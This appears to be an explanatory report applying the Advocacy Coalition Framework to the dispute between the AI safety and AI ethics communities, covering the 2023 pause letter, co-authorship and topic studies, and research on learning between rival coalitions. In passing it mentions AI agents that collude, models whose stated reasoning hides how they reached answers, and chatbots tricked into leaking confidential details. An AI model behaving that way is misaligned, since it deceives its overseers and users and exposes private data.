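# Can the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions learn from each other on technical disputes?

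## What are the two coalitions, and what counts as learning between them?

AI safety and AI ethics are two loosely organised movements of researchers, campaigners and policy specialists who try to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The AI safety coalition is mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from increasingly capable systems, including human extinction. The AI ethics coalition is mainly concerned with harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They compete for the attention of the same legislators, funders and journalists, and often disagree about technical questions that affect policy, such as what current models can do and what a given test measures.

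According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought until 2022 that the two names were nearly synonymous. Aaronson, who took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, later told an audience in Texas that he had discovered the two communities "despise each other". Political scientists have studied rival camps like these since the 1980s, mostly in disputes over the environment and energy, and have long asked when opponents learn from each other.

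### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel drew wide public attention in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Its signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

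The first work in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three of its authors, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticised the letter within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a scholar implied only that the scholar supported that one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, defended the letter, saying that unlikely events with devastating consequences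 deserve attention.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were among the main risks of AI. But they argued that in each case the letter focused on a speculative version of the problem instead of one that was already hurting people. The letter warned of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that distributing propaganda is harder than writing it, and that no prominent campaign had yet used the available open models. They said the actual problem was people trusting plausible errors, such as the mistakes the news site CNET had found in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. In response to the fear that AI would take all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used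 without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. In response to the fear of losing control of civilisation, they pointed to chatbots that outsiders could already trick into leaking confidential details.

This exchange mixes several kinds of disagreement. The two sides disagree about whether writing or distribution limits a propaganda campaign, which is a factual question that someone could investigate. They also disagree about whether an artist's loss today should come before a possible disaster later, but that is a question of priorities, and such an investigation would do little to settle it. Mitchell's remark about the institute's supporters concerns the interests behind the letter. Readers who don't separate these disagreements could easily conclude that the two sides disagree about everything.

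### What each coalition worries about

Members of the AI safety coalition argue that AI capabilities are growing fast and unpredictably, while no one has a dependable way to make a powerful system's goals compatible with people's. If this continues, they say, developers may build autonomous agents that nobody can restrain, or a powerful actor may use such systems against everyone else. The damage could be irreversible and could affect future generations as well as people alive today. They therefore think waiting for proof would be a poor policy, because proof might come only when the disaster happens.

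Members of the AI ethics coalition start from harms with known victims. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. These harms fall heavily on people with little power to resist them. On this view, the people who build and deploy AI systems could choose otherwise, and society should hold them responsible. Hanna and Bender also want policy to rest on sound research into actual harms. They object that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories or from academics with heavy industry funding, who withhold what others would need to check the results.

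*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces part of the conflict to a disagreement about probability. People on the safety side generally think that uncontrollable agents will become possible if AI keeps developing, while people on the ethics side have generally thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in their values, and this difference would remain even if they agreed on the probability of a catastrophe. Safety work mostly reflects a concern for the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, whereas ethics work gives priority to those who already carry most of the burden.

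The same authors warn against taking the two labels too seriously. A wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is also a safety problem, and a duty to future generations is also an ethical claim. Both sides want enforceable rules, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously enough, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats. She had argued in her research that present systems could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, Bender rejects talk of a "schism" because the word implies that the two groups were once one.

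### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) in the 1980s. According to Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework*, the founders were dissatisfied with the textbook picture of policymaking as an orderly cycle of stages and thought scholars gave too little attention to scientific and technical information. In the ACF, coalitions with shared beliefs compete over policy for years, each trying to turn its beliefs into law first.

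The coalitions compete in a policy subsystem, which is made up of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one topic in one territory. AI policy in the United States is one subsystem, and AI policy in California is a smaller one within it. Participants include officials, companies and campaigners, as well as scientists and journalists who try to affect the outcome. A researcher who testifies before a committee about the dangers of a model is therefore a participant, even if the testimony is neutral.

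An advocacy coalition is a set of actors in a subsystem who share basic beliefs about the policy topic and coordinate their actions. Coordination can be strong, as when groups make and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when they only exchange information or adjust their actions to suit a common goal. Weible and Nohrstedt report that subsystems regularly contain one to five coalitions. It is unclear whether AI safety and AI ethics meet this definition, so "coalition" is best taken as a working description. Open letters are evidence of coordination, but people sign them for different reasons, and how separate the two research fields are is an empirical question. ACF researchers also recommend following a subsystem for ten years or more, and the AI dispute has been prominent for much less time than that.

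Beliefs, in the ACF, come in a hierarchy. Deep core beliefs are general values and assumptions that a person carries into every topic. Policy core beliefs are basic positions on the topic of the subsystem. Secondary beliefs are narrow views about particular facts, rules and instruments. The pause letter and the replies to it supply an example of all three:

- **Deep core:** Decisions that could reshape society belong to the public and its institutions. The signatories appealed to this value when they wrote that such choices should not fall to "unelected tech leaders".
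- **Policy core:** Regulators should control the most capable models themselves, through oversight, tracking and, if necessary, a halt to training. Kapoor and Narayanan took a different position, that regulators should apply product safety and consumer protection law to each use of a model.
- **Secondary:** "More powerful than GPT-4" is a workable place to draw the line. Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what the phrase covered. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff wrote of models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a smaller model can be the more capable one.

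Many people in the ethics coalition would readily accept the deep core belief in this example. Their disagreement is in the policy core, over what the rules should govern. Someone could also change their mind about the GPT-4 threshold, look for a better one, and still want to regulate models by capability. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people in general to give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in the policy core.

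The ACF also includes what Sabatier and his colleagues called the devil shift, the tendency to exaggerate both the power and the malice of the other side. Their explanation draws on psychology: people have limited attention, so they filter what they see through what they already believe, and they remember losses better than gains. After a few years of mixed results, each coalition may feel that its rival usually wins.

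Both sides of the AI dispute have made accusations that would fit this description. Bristow and colleagues record ethics researchers accusing the safety side of hijacking the public conversation and helping companies recruit, and safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as a contest for status. But a hostile accusation can be correct, and the devil shift refers only to the part that goes beyond the facts. For example, the Musk Foundation did fund the Future of Life Institute, but Reuters overstated the link by first calling the foundation the institute's primary donor, which it later corrected to a major donor.

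### What learning is, and what it is not

Weible and Nohrstedt, following the framework's founders, define policy-oriented learning as "enduring alterations of thought or behavioral intentions" that come from experience and concern what people want from policy or how to attain it. The change has to last, so a concession made at a workshop and forgotten by the next hearing does not count. It also has to result from experience or new information, so changing position on a funder's instructions does not count either. Learning is cross-coalition when the change results from contact with a rival coalition or its evidence. For example, a safety researcher would show cross-coalition learning on a secondary belief if they read a critique of a capability test by someone in the ethics coalition, concluded that the test does not measure what its makers intended, and still discounted its scores a year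 later.

Scholars often define learning more broadly. *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) includes the strengthening of existing beliefs as well as their revision, and Weible and Nohrstedt include knowledge of effective strategy. These definitions are reasonable for studying policymaking as a whole, but they are too broad for asking whether rivals learn from each other, because almost any encounter makes people more confident in their beliefs or slightly better at strategy.

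Reinforcement, in which new information leaves people more confident in what they already believed, is the easiest of these effects to mistake for learning. Moyson and colleagues describe research on shale gas policy in British Columbia in which most participants became either stronger opponents or stronger proponents as they took in new information. The researchers called this learning in a broad sense, but it didn't require anyone to accept a point from the other side. Reinforcement can be rational, since good evidence for a view should raise confidence in it. A safety advocate may be right to raise their estimate of catastrophic risk after a worrying test result, but that doesn't count as cross-coalition learning. Lowering the estimate after reading a critic does, even if the advocate still thinks the risk is serious.

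A compromise can change policy without changing anyone's beliefs, so Weible and Nohrstedt treat negotiated agreement and learning as separate paths to policy change. Rivals most often negotiate because of a "hurting stalemate", in which both find the present situation unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to take its case. In a Belgian reform of mental health care, which Moyson and colleagues summarise, reformers and traditionalists negotiated a plausible arrangement without resolving their disagreements. An AI bill could come about in the same way, with tests for dangerous capabilities to satisfy one coalition and audits for discrimination to satisfy the other, even if each accepted the other's clause only to get its own.

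A joint statement is even weaker evidence of learning. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter asking for three American policies to deal with both present harms and emerging threats. A letter like this shows that its signatories found wording they could all accept. Some of them may have changed their minds while drafting it, but they may also have agreed on those points all along, or chosen phrases broad enough to cover their disagreement. To find out, we would need to compare what they believed before and afterwards.

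The remaining case is better knowledge of an opponent's tactics, which the usual ACF definition counts as learning but the narrow sense does not. For example, an ethics organisation might notice how much influence safety groups have gained by placing sympathetic people in government offices, and start its own fellowship. It would have learned something useful from a rival, but nothing about AI or which rules would reduce harm. The two coalitions would probably just compete on more equal terms.

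Learning in the narrow sense does not have to be mutual. ACF researchers routinely ask whether one coalition is learning more than another, and there is no reason to expect an even exchange on a question where one side has better data. Learning also does not have to end in agreement. Two people may come to share an estimate of how much a model helps a would-be attacker and still disagree about whether that risk justifies restrictions. Moyson found something close to this among people involved in opening two Belgian network industries to competition. They kept their policy preferences even when they acknowledged that their beliefs about the effects of those policies had changed. They had learned by the definition above, but the policies they supported would not have shown it.

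## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics in practice?

Without contact, the two coalitions would have few chances to learn from each other. Most measurements of their contact cover researchers, because published papers record who worked with whom and on what. There is much less evidence about the campaigners, officials and companies that try to influence AI policy.

### Who writes papers with whom

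In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve computer science conferences from 2020 to 2025. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one term from hand-compiled lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to filter out papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

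Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. The two pure groups were almost equal in size, at 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers. For the network of authors, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

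In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same field. If people in two fields of similar size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Part of this separation follows from the method, however. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they will tend to get similar labels whatever they believe. By these definitions, someone who has used only safety terms cannot have written with someone who has used only ethics terms, because their joint paper would contain neither. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve people who have used both vocabularies but whom Roytburg and Miller counted on one side. Such people are common, since 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller found that the separation was well above chance when they compared it with networks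 in which they had shuffled the authors' labels. But shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, so the comparison cannot measure how much of the separation comes from them.

They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. (In their abstract they attribute more than 85% of the bridging links to 5% of papers, but their results give the figure for authors.) They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of people. Yet the share was 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, and 77.0% when they rewired the network at random while keeping each author's number of ties the same. Most of the concentration would therefore appear in any network where a few people have very many co-authors.

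Removing the best-connected authors made the fields more separate. The share of collaborations within one field rose to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and to 90.7% without the top 400. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the chains running through the top 1% of authors disappear after 100 removals, but 1% of 4,564 is only about 46 people, and the same chains disappeared from the randomised networks. Their count of how many pairs can reach each other is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, so the two fields are modestly further apart than expected by chance.

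None of this measures what researchers believe. Researchers write together because they share a laboratory, a supervisor or a grant, and two people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still design a fairness test together. Others may read each other's work closely without ever writing together. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, which is compatible with a good deal of intellectual exchange. Their labels also describe what researchers study rather than what worries them. They count robustness as part of safety research, for example, but an engineer who makes an image classifier more reliable on noisy photographs may have no opinion about human extinction.

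### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the problems that researchers in each field study. Their ethics collection is all 1,770 papers from two conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). Safety research has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from their own earlier review and 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and of individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

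The two collections therefore use different criteria. A paper counts as ethics because of where it appeared, even if its subject is catastrophic risk, whereas a paper counts as safety only if it is about safety. The collections leave out work on the ethics, law or philosophy of AI that appeared elsewhere, and the blog posts in which safety researchers do much of their arguing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first used software to compare vocabulary and group papers by topic. They used the results to draw up detailed lists of the risks each field studies and the remedies it proposes. One of them then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. An ethics paper that fell into a safety category was a sign of overlap. Because only one person sorted the papers, we can't tell how often a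 second reader would have agreed.

Some problems were studied almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers studied the use of algorithms to manage workers, automated decisions that people cannot appeal, and data collection without consent. Safety researchers studied systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in their research, which safety researchers almost never do.

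But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven problems that both fields study, usually from different angles:

| Shared problem | Usual angle in ethics research | Usual angle in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Explanations that affected people can use | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Poorly specified systems | Misunderstandings with users, and biases that emerge in use | Wrong requirements or misjudged capabilities |
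| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair and equitable outcomes | Robustness, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Opaque training data | Origin, copyright and abusive content | Memorisation and generalisation |
| Data that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Impersonation and unethical commands | Attacks on models and their training data |

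Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can work on the same problem but have different questions about it. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants an explanation they can contest, while an engineer looking for hidden goals wants to know what happens inside the network. Even great progress on one might not help the other. Benchmarks are a more promising area of overlap. Researchers in both fields worry about tests that give inflated scores, leak into training data or measure the wrong thing, so showing that a particular test is faulty would matter to both.

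The two collections have also become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists from the two fields matched in each year. The average similarity rose, mainly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. This may reflect a growing interest among safety researchers in social questions. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the recent part of the rise may come from AI writing tools, which make abstracts sound the same. Both fields also turned to large language models over the same period, which could bring their vocabularies closer without changing what their researchers believe.

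### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Two sides that work on overlapping topics can still interact in different ways, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, for example by calling for everyone to get on with the technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or a committee but keep to separate panels and don't question each other's assumptions. In critical bridging, they say openly where they differ and cooperate on selected problems, for instance by holding structured debates or jointly attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

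AI safety and AI ethics researchers can share a venue without engaging with each other's work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring the fields together, but Roytburg and Miller observe that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks. A researcher could therefore attend every year without having to answer a critic from the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers separated in this way often reinvent each other's concepts.

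They recommend critical bridging, starting from shared problems instead of trying to merge the communities or their worldviews. Their data do not test this recommendation, because the data cover what papers are about and not how their authors treat opponents. They also set aside cases in which the two sides want incompatible things. They concede that confrontation may be more useful in those cases than a compromise that weakens regulation or lets a company look responsible without changing anything.

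### Is the binary false?

Bristow and colleagues reject the idea of two camps. They list many questions on which people who work on AI disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, how much control individuals should have over AI systems, and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. Answers to some of these may correlate with the divide between safety and ethics, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither label. Other groups, including computer security professionals, open-source developers and people who want to speed up AI development, belong to neither camp. Both the political left and the political right include people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who reject that worry.

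They worry that the labels could become self-fulfilling. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when separate disagreements line up behind the same two groups. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim is persuasive because it comes from the unexpected side. Examples include a safety researcher who defends work on discrimination and an ethics researcher who says that some recent advances are more than hype.

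The large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network supports this argument only to some extent, since a prolific author needs just one stray term from the other list to count as mixed. Bristow and colleagues rely on examples and citations, and they know of no comprehensive map of opinion on AI. They also accept that the two communities come from different disciplines and in many cases have hardly interacted. Both descriptions can be true, because someone may hold a mixture of views and still write, campaign and apply for money with only one group.

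### Do they pass the test for coalitions?

The ACF defines a coalition by shared policy core beliefs and coordination. This test concerns policy, not research, so neither co-authorship nor similar abstracts can show that a group meets it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how convincing they found various accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Surveys like this come closer to measuring the relevant beliefs, but they don't measure coordination.

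Climate policy offers a better model. *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration* (Karimo, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) analysed surveys of about 750 organisations in 11 countries, including ministries, businesses, research institutes and campaign groups. Each organisation named the others it collaborated with long-term on climate policy, and rated its agreement with 30 to 67 statements, depending on the country. To find out what kind of agreement goes with collaboration, Karimo and colleagues compared general beliefs about the problem, beliefs about particular policy instruments, and "divisive beliefs", the ten statements in each country on which answers varied most.

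Their statistical model estimates the odds that two organisations collaborate from the similarity of their beliefs, allowing for other influences such as a reputation for power or shared partners. Similarity runs from 0 for the least similar pair in a country to 1 for the most similar. An estimate of *b* means that moving from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of collaboration by *e* to the power *b*, with the rest of the network held fixed. For divisive beliefs, *b* was 0.53 in Ireland, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and 2.71 in Japan, which multiplies them by about 15.

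Agreement on divisive beliefs predicted collaboration in ten of the eleven countries and was the strongest of the three predictors in five. Agreement on general beliefs also predicted collaboration in ten countries, but was clearly the strongest predictor in only two. Agreement on beliefs about instruments predicted it in eight and was the strongest in two. Agreement on divisive beliefs was therefore the best predictor overall, though not by much. Because each country was surveyed only once, it is hard to tell whether organisations choose partners who agree with them or come to agree with the partners they have.

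Almost everyone in the survey accepted that climate change was happening and that people contributed to it, so these fundamental beliefs could not separate one group of organisations from another. Whether nuclear power would help was among the most divisive questions in nine countries. It was not divisive in Germany, which had recently decided to abandon nuclear power, or in Portugal, which had no reactors.

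For AI, this suggests that the number of coalitions depends on what people in the subsystem are arguing about. Safety and ethics advocates both want enforceable rules for AI companies, which can divide them both from people who oppose such rules. When a legislature is deciding whether to regulate AI at all, the two groups may therefore behave as one coalition. They may behave as two when it has decided to regulate and is choosing between limits on the most capable models and rules for particular uses. A study of only the first kind of debate might miss the deep split that a study of the second would find.

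### Industry and the opponents of regulation

The few studies of AI policy actors fit this pattern. An ACF analysis of American AI policy under President Biden, co-written by Müller-Perron (2025), identified two coalitions: "innovation regulationists," who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists," who wanted stricter controls. It did not identify a separate AI safety coalition. According to the analysis, the innovation regulationists succeeded in keeping regulation limited.

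*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) found a different divide in Europe, among civil society groups that tried to influence the EU's AI Act. Established digital rights organisations prioritised fundamental rights, while newer, US-based groups specialising in AI mainly wanted protection against existential and systemic risks. Fenner argues that civil society has so little room to influence EU policy that one view of risk is likely to prevail over the other. The study is the clearest evidence that the divide between safety and ethics exists among policy actors as well as researchers. But Fenner reconstructed the arguments of only two organisations, chosen because they exemplify the split, so the study cannot show how many others fall on each side.

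Companies complicate the division between AI safety and AI ethics. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examined the 10,068 comments that the White House received on its plan for AI policy. Industry generally asked for light regulation and American leadership, while civil society asked for accountability and protection from harm. Within industry, established suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the leading AI laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms mostly wanted to move faster. Hardly any company besides Anthropic argued for safety in the sense of preventing catastrophe.

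These results are only a rough guide to coalitions. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments into six predefined worldviews. These already separated safety advocates from advocates of responsible or public-interest AI, so they could not discover whether the groups belong together. They also counted trade associations, governments and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan as civil society. A written comment also shows what an organisation wants, but not whom it works with.

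Industry probably forms the core of another coalition, which opposes strong regulation, though not every company belongs to it. Some people in the ethics coalition would put parts of the safety coalition there too. As Bristow and colleagues describe it, their reasoning is that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful, attracts investment, and may draw regulators' attention away from copyright or labour. Even if this is correct, it shows only that companies benefit from what safety advocates say. A safety group that lobbies for binding limits on the laboratories does not share the policy core beliefs of a coalition that opposes such limits.

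The camps also coordinate to some extent. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, announced a declaration of 33 principles for AI. Participants wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). This took more coordination than signing a letter does. The supporters include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists prominent in AI safety, and Meredith Whittaker, a long-standing critic of the technology industry's power. Trade unions, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also support it. Supporters this varied probably agree on too little outside the 33 principles to count as a coalition in the ACF sense. Organisations on the present-harm side also have their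 own alliances, such as the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute promotes and which draws on groups concerned with labour, climate, immigration and children's safety online.

Researchers elsewhere have begun to map AI policy debates from public statements. Lemke, Trein and Varone collected 6,421 statements from German parties, interest groups, experts and officials, and *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) applies the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) to Chinese news coverage. Public statements are reasonable evidence of what people want others to think they believe, but they are a poor guide to who plans strategy with whom, because organisations often keep that private.

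No one appears to have asked the organisations in an AI policy subsystem both what they believe and whom they regularly work with, as Karimo and colleagues did for climate policy. Such a survey would need to include companies and government agencies, since a sample of only safety and ethics groups would make their disagreement look like the main division. It would also need to ask about specific choices, such as whether a regulator should be able to stop a model's training, because nearly everyone can agree that AI should be safe and fair. Repeating the survey as debate on a bill moved from whether to regulate to how would show whether the two groups separate at that point or had been working separately all along.

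## When do rival coalitions learn from each other?

Coalitions that rarely work together can still learn from each other under some conditions, and the founders of the ACF proposed five hypotheses about what those conditions are. Researchers have since looked for such learning in long disputes over forests, gas wells, medicines, pensions and the climate. They have found some, but reinforcement of existing beliefs seems to be more common.

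### The five hypotheses

According to the conflict hypothesis, rivals are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict between them is moderate. Weible and Nohrstedt explain that when there is little conflict, both coalitions have more pressing things to do than study each other's arguments. When conflict is intense, people put their effort into defending their own position and refuting their opponents. Moderate conflict is threatening enough to hold people's attention but not so threatening that they become entrenched. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the relationship as an inverted quadratic, with learning rising and then falling as conflict increases.

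The conflict hypothesis also includes two conditions. Each coalition needs the technical resources for an informed debate, such as staff who can find the faults in a study. The dispute must also involve secondary beliefs on at least one side, because neither side can easily give way when core beliefs conflict. An AI safety researcher can readily concede that a capability test is badly designed, but conceding that catastrophic risk is a distraction would mean giving up almost their entire position.

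This hypothesis is hard to refute. Unless researchers measure conflict separately from learning, they can blame any coalition's failure to learn on too much or too little conflict.

The forum hypothesis is that opponents learn more when they meet in a professional forum, where experts from rival coalitions debate under shared professional norms. The forum must be prestigious enough that experts on each side would lose out by staying away. Such forums would probably help because people with similar training share standards for judging evidence and care what their peers think of them. An expert who ignored a good objection would lose standing. Studies of particular forums have given mixed results.

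Under the data hypothesis, rivals should learn more from each other when there are quantitative data and theory that both accept, and less when the evidence is subjective or missing. When both sides trust a measurement, the losing side can't easily dismiss an unwelcome result by attacking the quality of the data. ACF researchers call this property of a question analytical tractability, meaning how far people can answer it with data, theory and methods that both sides accept.

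According to the natural-systems hypothesis, rivals should also find it easier to learn about rivers or forests than about purely social or political matters. Natural systems do not react to published forecasts about them, whereas a company might change its plans in response to one. Scientists can also run controlled experiments more easily on natural systems. AI has features of both kinds of subject. Researchers can test a trained model thousands of times under the same conditions, but the companies that train models and the people who misuse them can respond to the tests.

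According to the broker hypothesis, technical information can affect policy, at least in the short run, even when neither coalition changes its mind, if it changes what policy brokers think. A policy broker is someone whose main aim is to limit conflict and find a workable solution. For example, a committee chair with no stake in the quarrel between safety and ethics might read both sides' evidence about a test required by a bill and remove the requirement. Weible and Nohrstedt add that a broker could belong to any kind of organisation, and that brokers may learn first and help the coalitions to learn later.

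### A checklist for technical disputes

Some of these hypotheses concern the setting of a debate, such as how heated it is or who mediates. Others concern the question itself, and these are more useful for deciding which disputes are worth investigating. They suggest five things to ask about any technical dispute. The checklist is not part of the ACF, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. **Is there a measure that both sides accept?** If two opponents agree beforehand on how to score a test, they will probably argue less about the scoring afterwards.
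2. **Is the belief at stake a secondary one?** People can give up a view about one test or threshold without rethinking what they want from regulation.
3. **Can someone test the matter by experiment?** Experiments can separate causes that usually occur together.
4. **Do the things studied react strategically?** If companies or attackers can change their behaviour once they know a result, the result may soon stop being true.
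5. **Will an answer arrive in time to matter?** A careful study does little for a dispute over a bill if it appears after the vote, or if it describes a model that developers have since replaced.

Rival coalitions are most likely to learn from evidence when the answer to the question about strategic reactions is no and the answers to the others are yes. The question about timing doesn't correspond to any of the five hypotheses. ACF researchers usually follow disputes for a decade or more, and an AI model, unlike an old forest, may be gone by the time they finish.

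A dispute that followed the 2023 pause letter shows how the checklist works. The two sides disagreed about whether writing or distribution limits a propaganda campaign. Both could probably accept a measure of success, such as how many people see a false story and believe it. Beliefs about propaganda are also secondary, since someone could stop worrying about it and still want limits on powerful models. Researchers can run experiments on whether people believe machine-written text, but they can't ethically run a real disinformation campaign. Propagandists and social media platforms also adapt to each other, so a finding about distribution might not last. Evidence could therefore settle the question of whether the text persuades people much sooner than the question of how dangerous AI propaganda is overall.

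### Does scientific information change people's positions?

Since the early 2010s, ACF researchers have followed a dispute in Colorado over fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground to crack rock and release oil and gas. In *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs, and Learning* (2023), Weible, Olofsson and Heikkila used 2013, 2015 and 2017 surveys of people trying to influence policy there. Most people reinforced their existing beliefs, and few changed them.

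*When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?* (Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak, 2020) used the 2015 and 2017 surveys to study how scientific information affects people's positions. It found that people were most likely to maintain or reinforce their existing position rather than change it. Whether they changed position depended on how they perceived the risks, how contentious they thought the issue was, their networks and their experience with science. All four factors describe the person receiving the information, so a better study would not necessarily have changed more minds.

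Surveys like these can miss gradual changes in people's views, which respondents may not notice or report. *Understanding a Period of Policy Change* (Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues, 2014) found that industry and environmental groups in Colorado diverged on fracking itself but converged somewhat on whether companies should disclose the chemicals they used.

Researchers have asked a similar question about the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where environmentalists and the timber industry fought bitterly in the 1980s over old trees and the northern spotted owl. In 1989, court injunctions halted more than 130 timber sales. President Clinton then asked a team of scientists to design a new policy, which became the Northwest Forest Plan of 1994. The plan covered more than 24 million acres of federal land and changed the main goal from producing timber to conserving biodiversity.

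For *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, Lange (2016) interviewed 20 people who had been active in the dispute since at least the late 1980s. Eight belonged to a coalition that wanted to preserve the forests and five to one that wanted timber. The other seven, many of them former Forest Service staff, wanted experts at the agency to make the decisions. Lange chose this case because it seemed to meet two of the ACF's conditions for learning. The plan had given each coalition some security, which should have reduced the conflict to a moderate level, and two decades of monitoring had produced plenty of data.

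Sixteen of the 20 had revised at least one belief, which looks encouraging at first sight. Fourteen had revised a secondary belief, and six or seven (Lange's totals differ) had revised a policy core belief.

But some of these changes would not count as cross-coalition learning and look much more like reinforcement. All five members of the timber coalition had revised secondary beliefs, but in every case they had come to think that conditions had deteriorated or that the Forest Service was performing worse. Four of the five also told Lange that experience had confirmed their opposition to the plan.

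The environmentalists had moved further from their old positions. One had wanted to ban all commercial logging in national forests, but now thought that thinning overgrown plantations would help them recover. Another had dismissed people who worried about a shortage of young, open forest, but changed his mind after seeing how rich in species the land around Mount St Helens became after the eruption. He attributed the change to what he saw there and not to his opponents, so people can evidently converge with a rival coalition without learning from it.

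Lange asked what had changed people's minds, and some gave more than one answer:

| What interviewees credited | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Their own impression of environmental or social conditions | 11 |
| Direct experience of putting policy into practice | 5 |
| Scientific or technical information | 4 |
| An easing of the conflict | 3 |

One environmentalist who had helped write the plan later took a leading job at a fire-prone forest and found that criticising the Forest Service had been much easier than doing its work.

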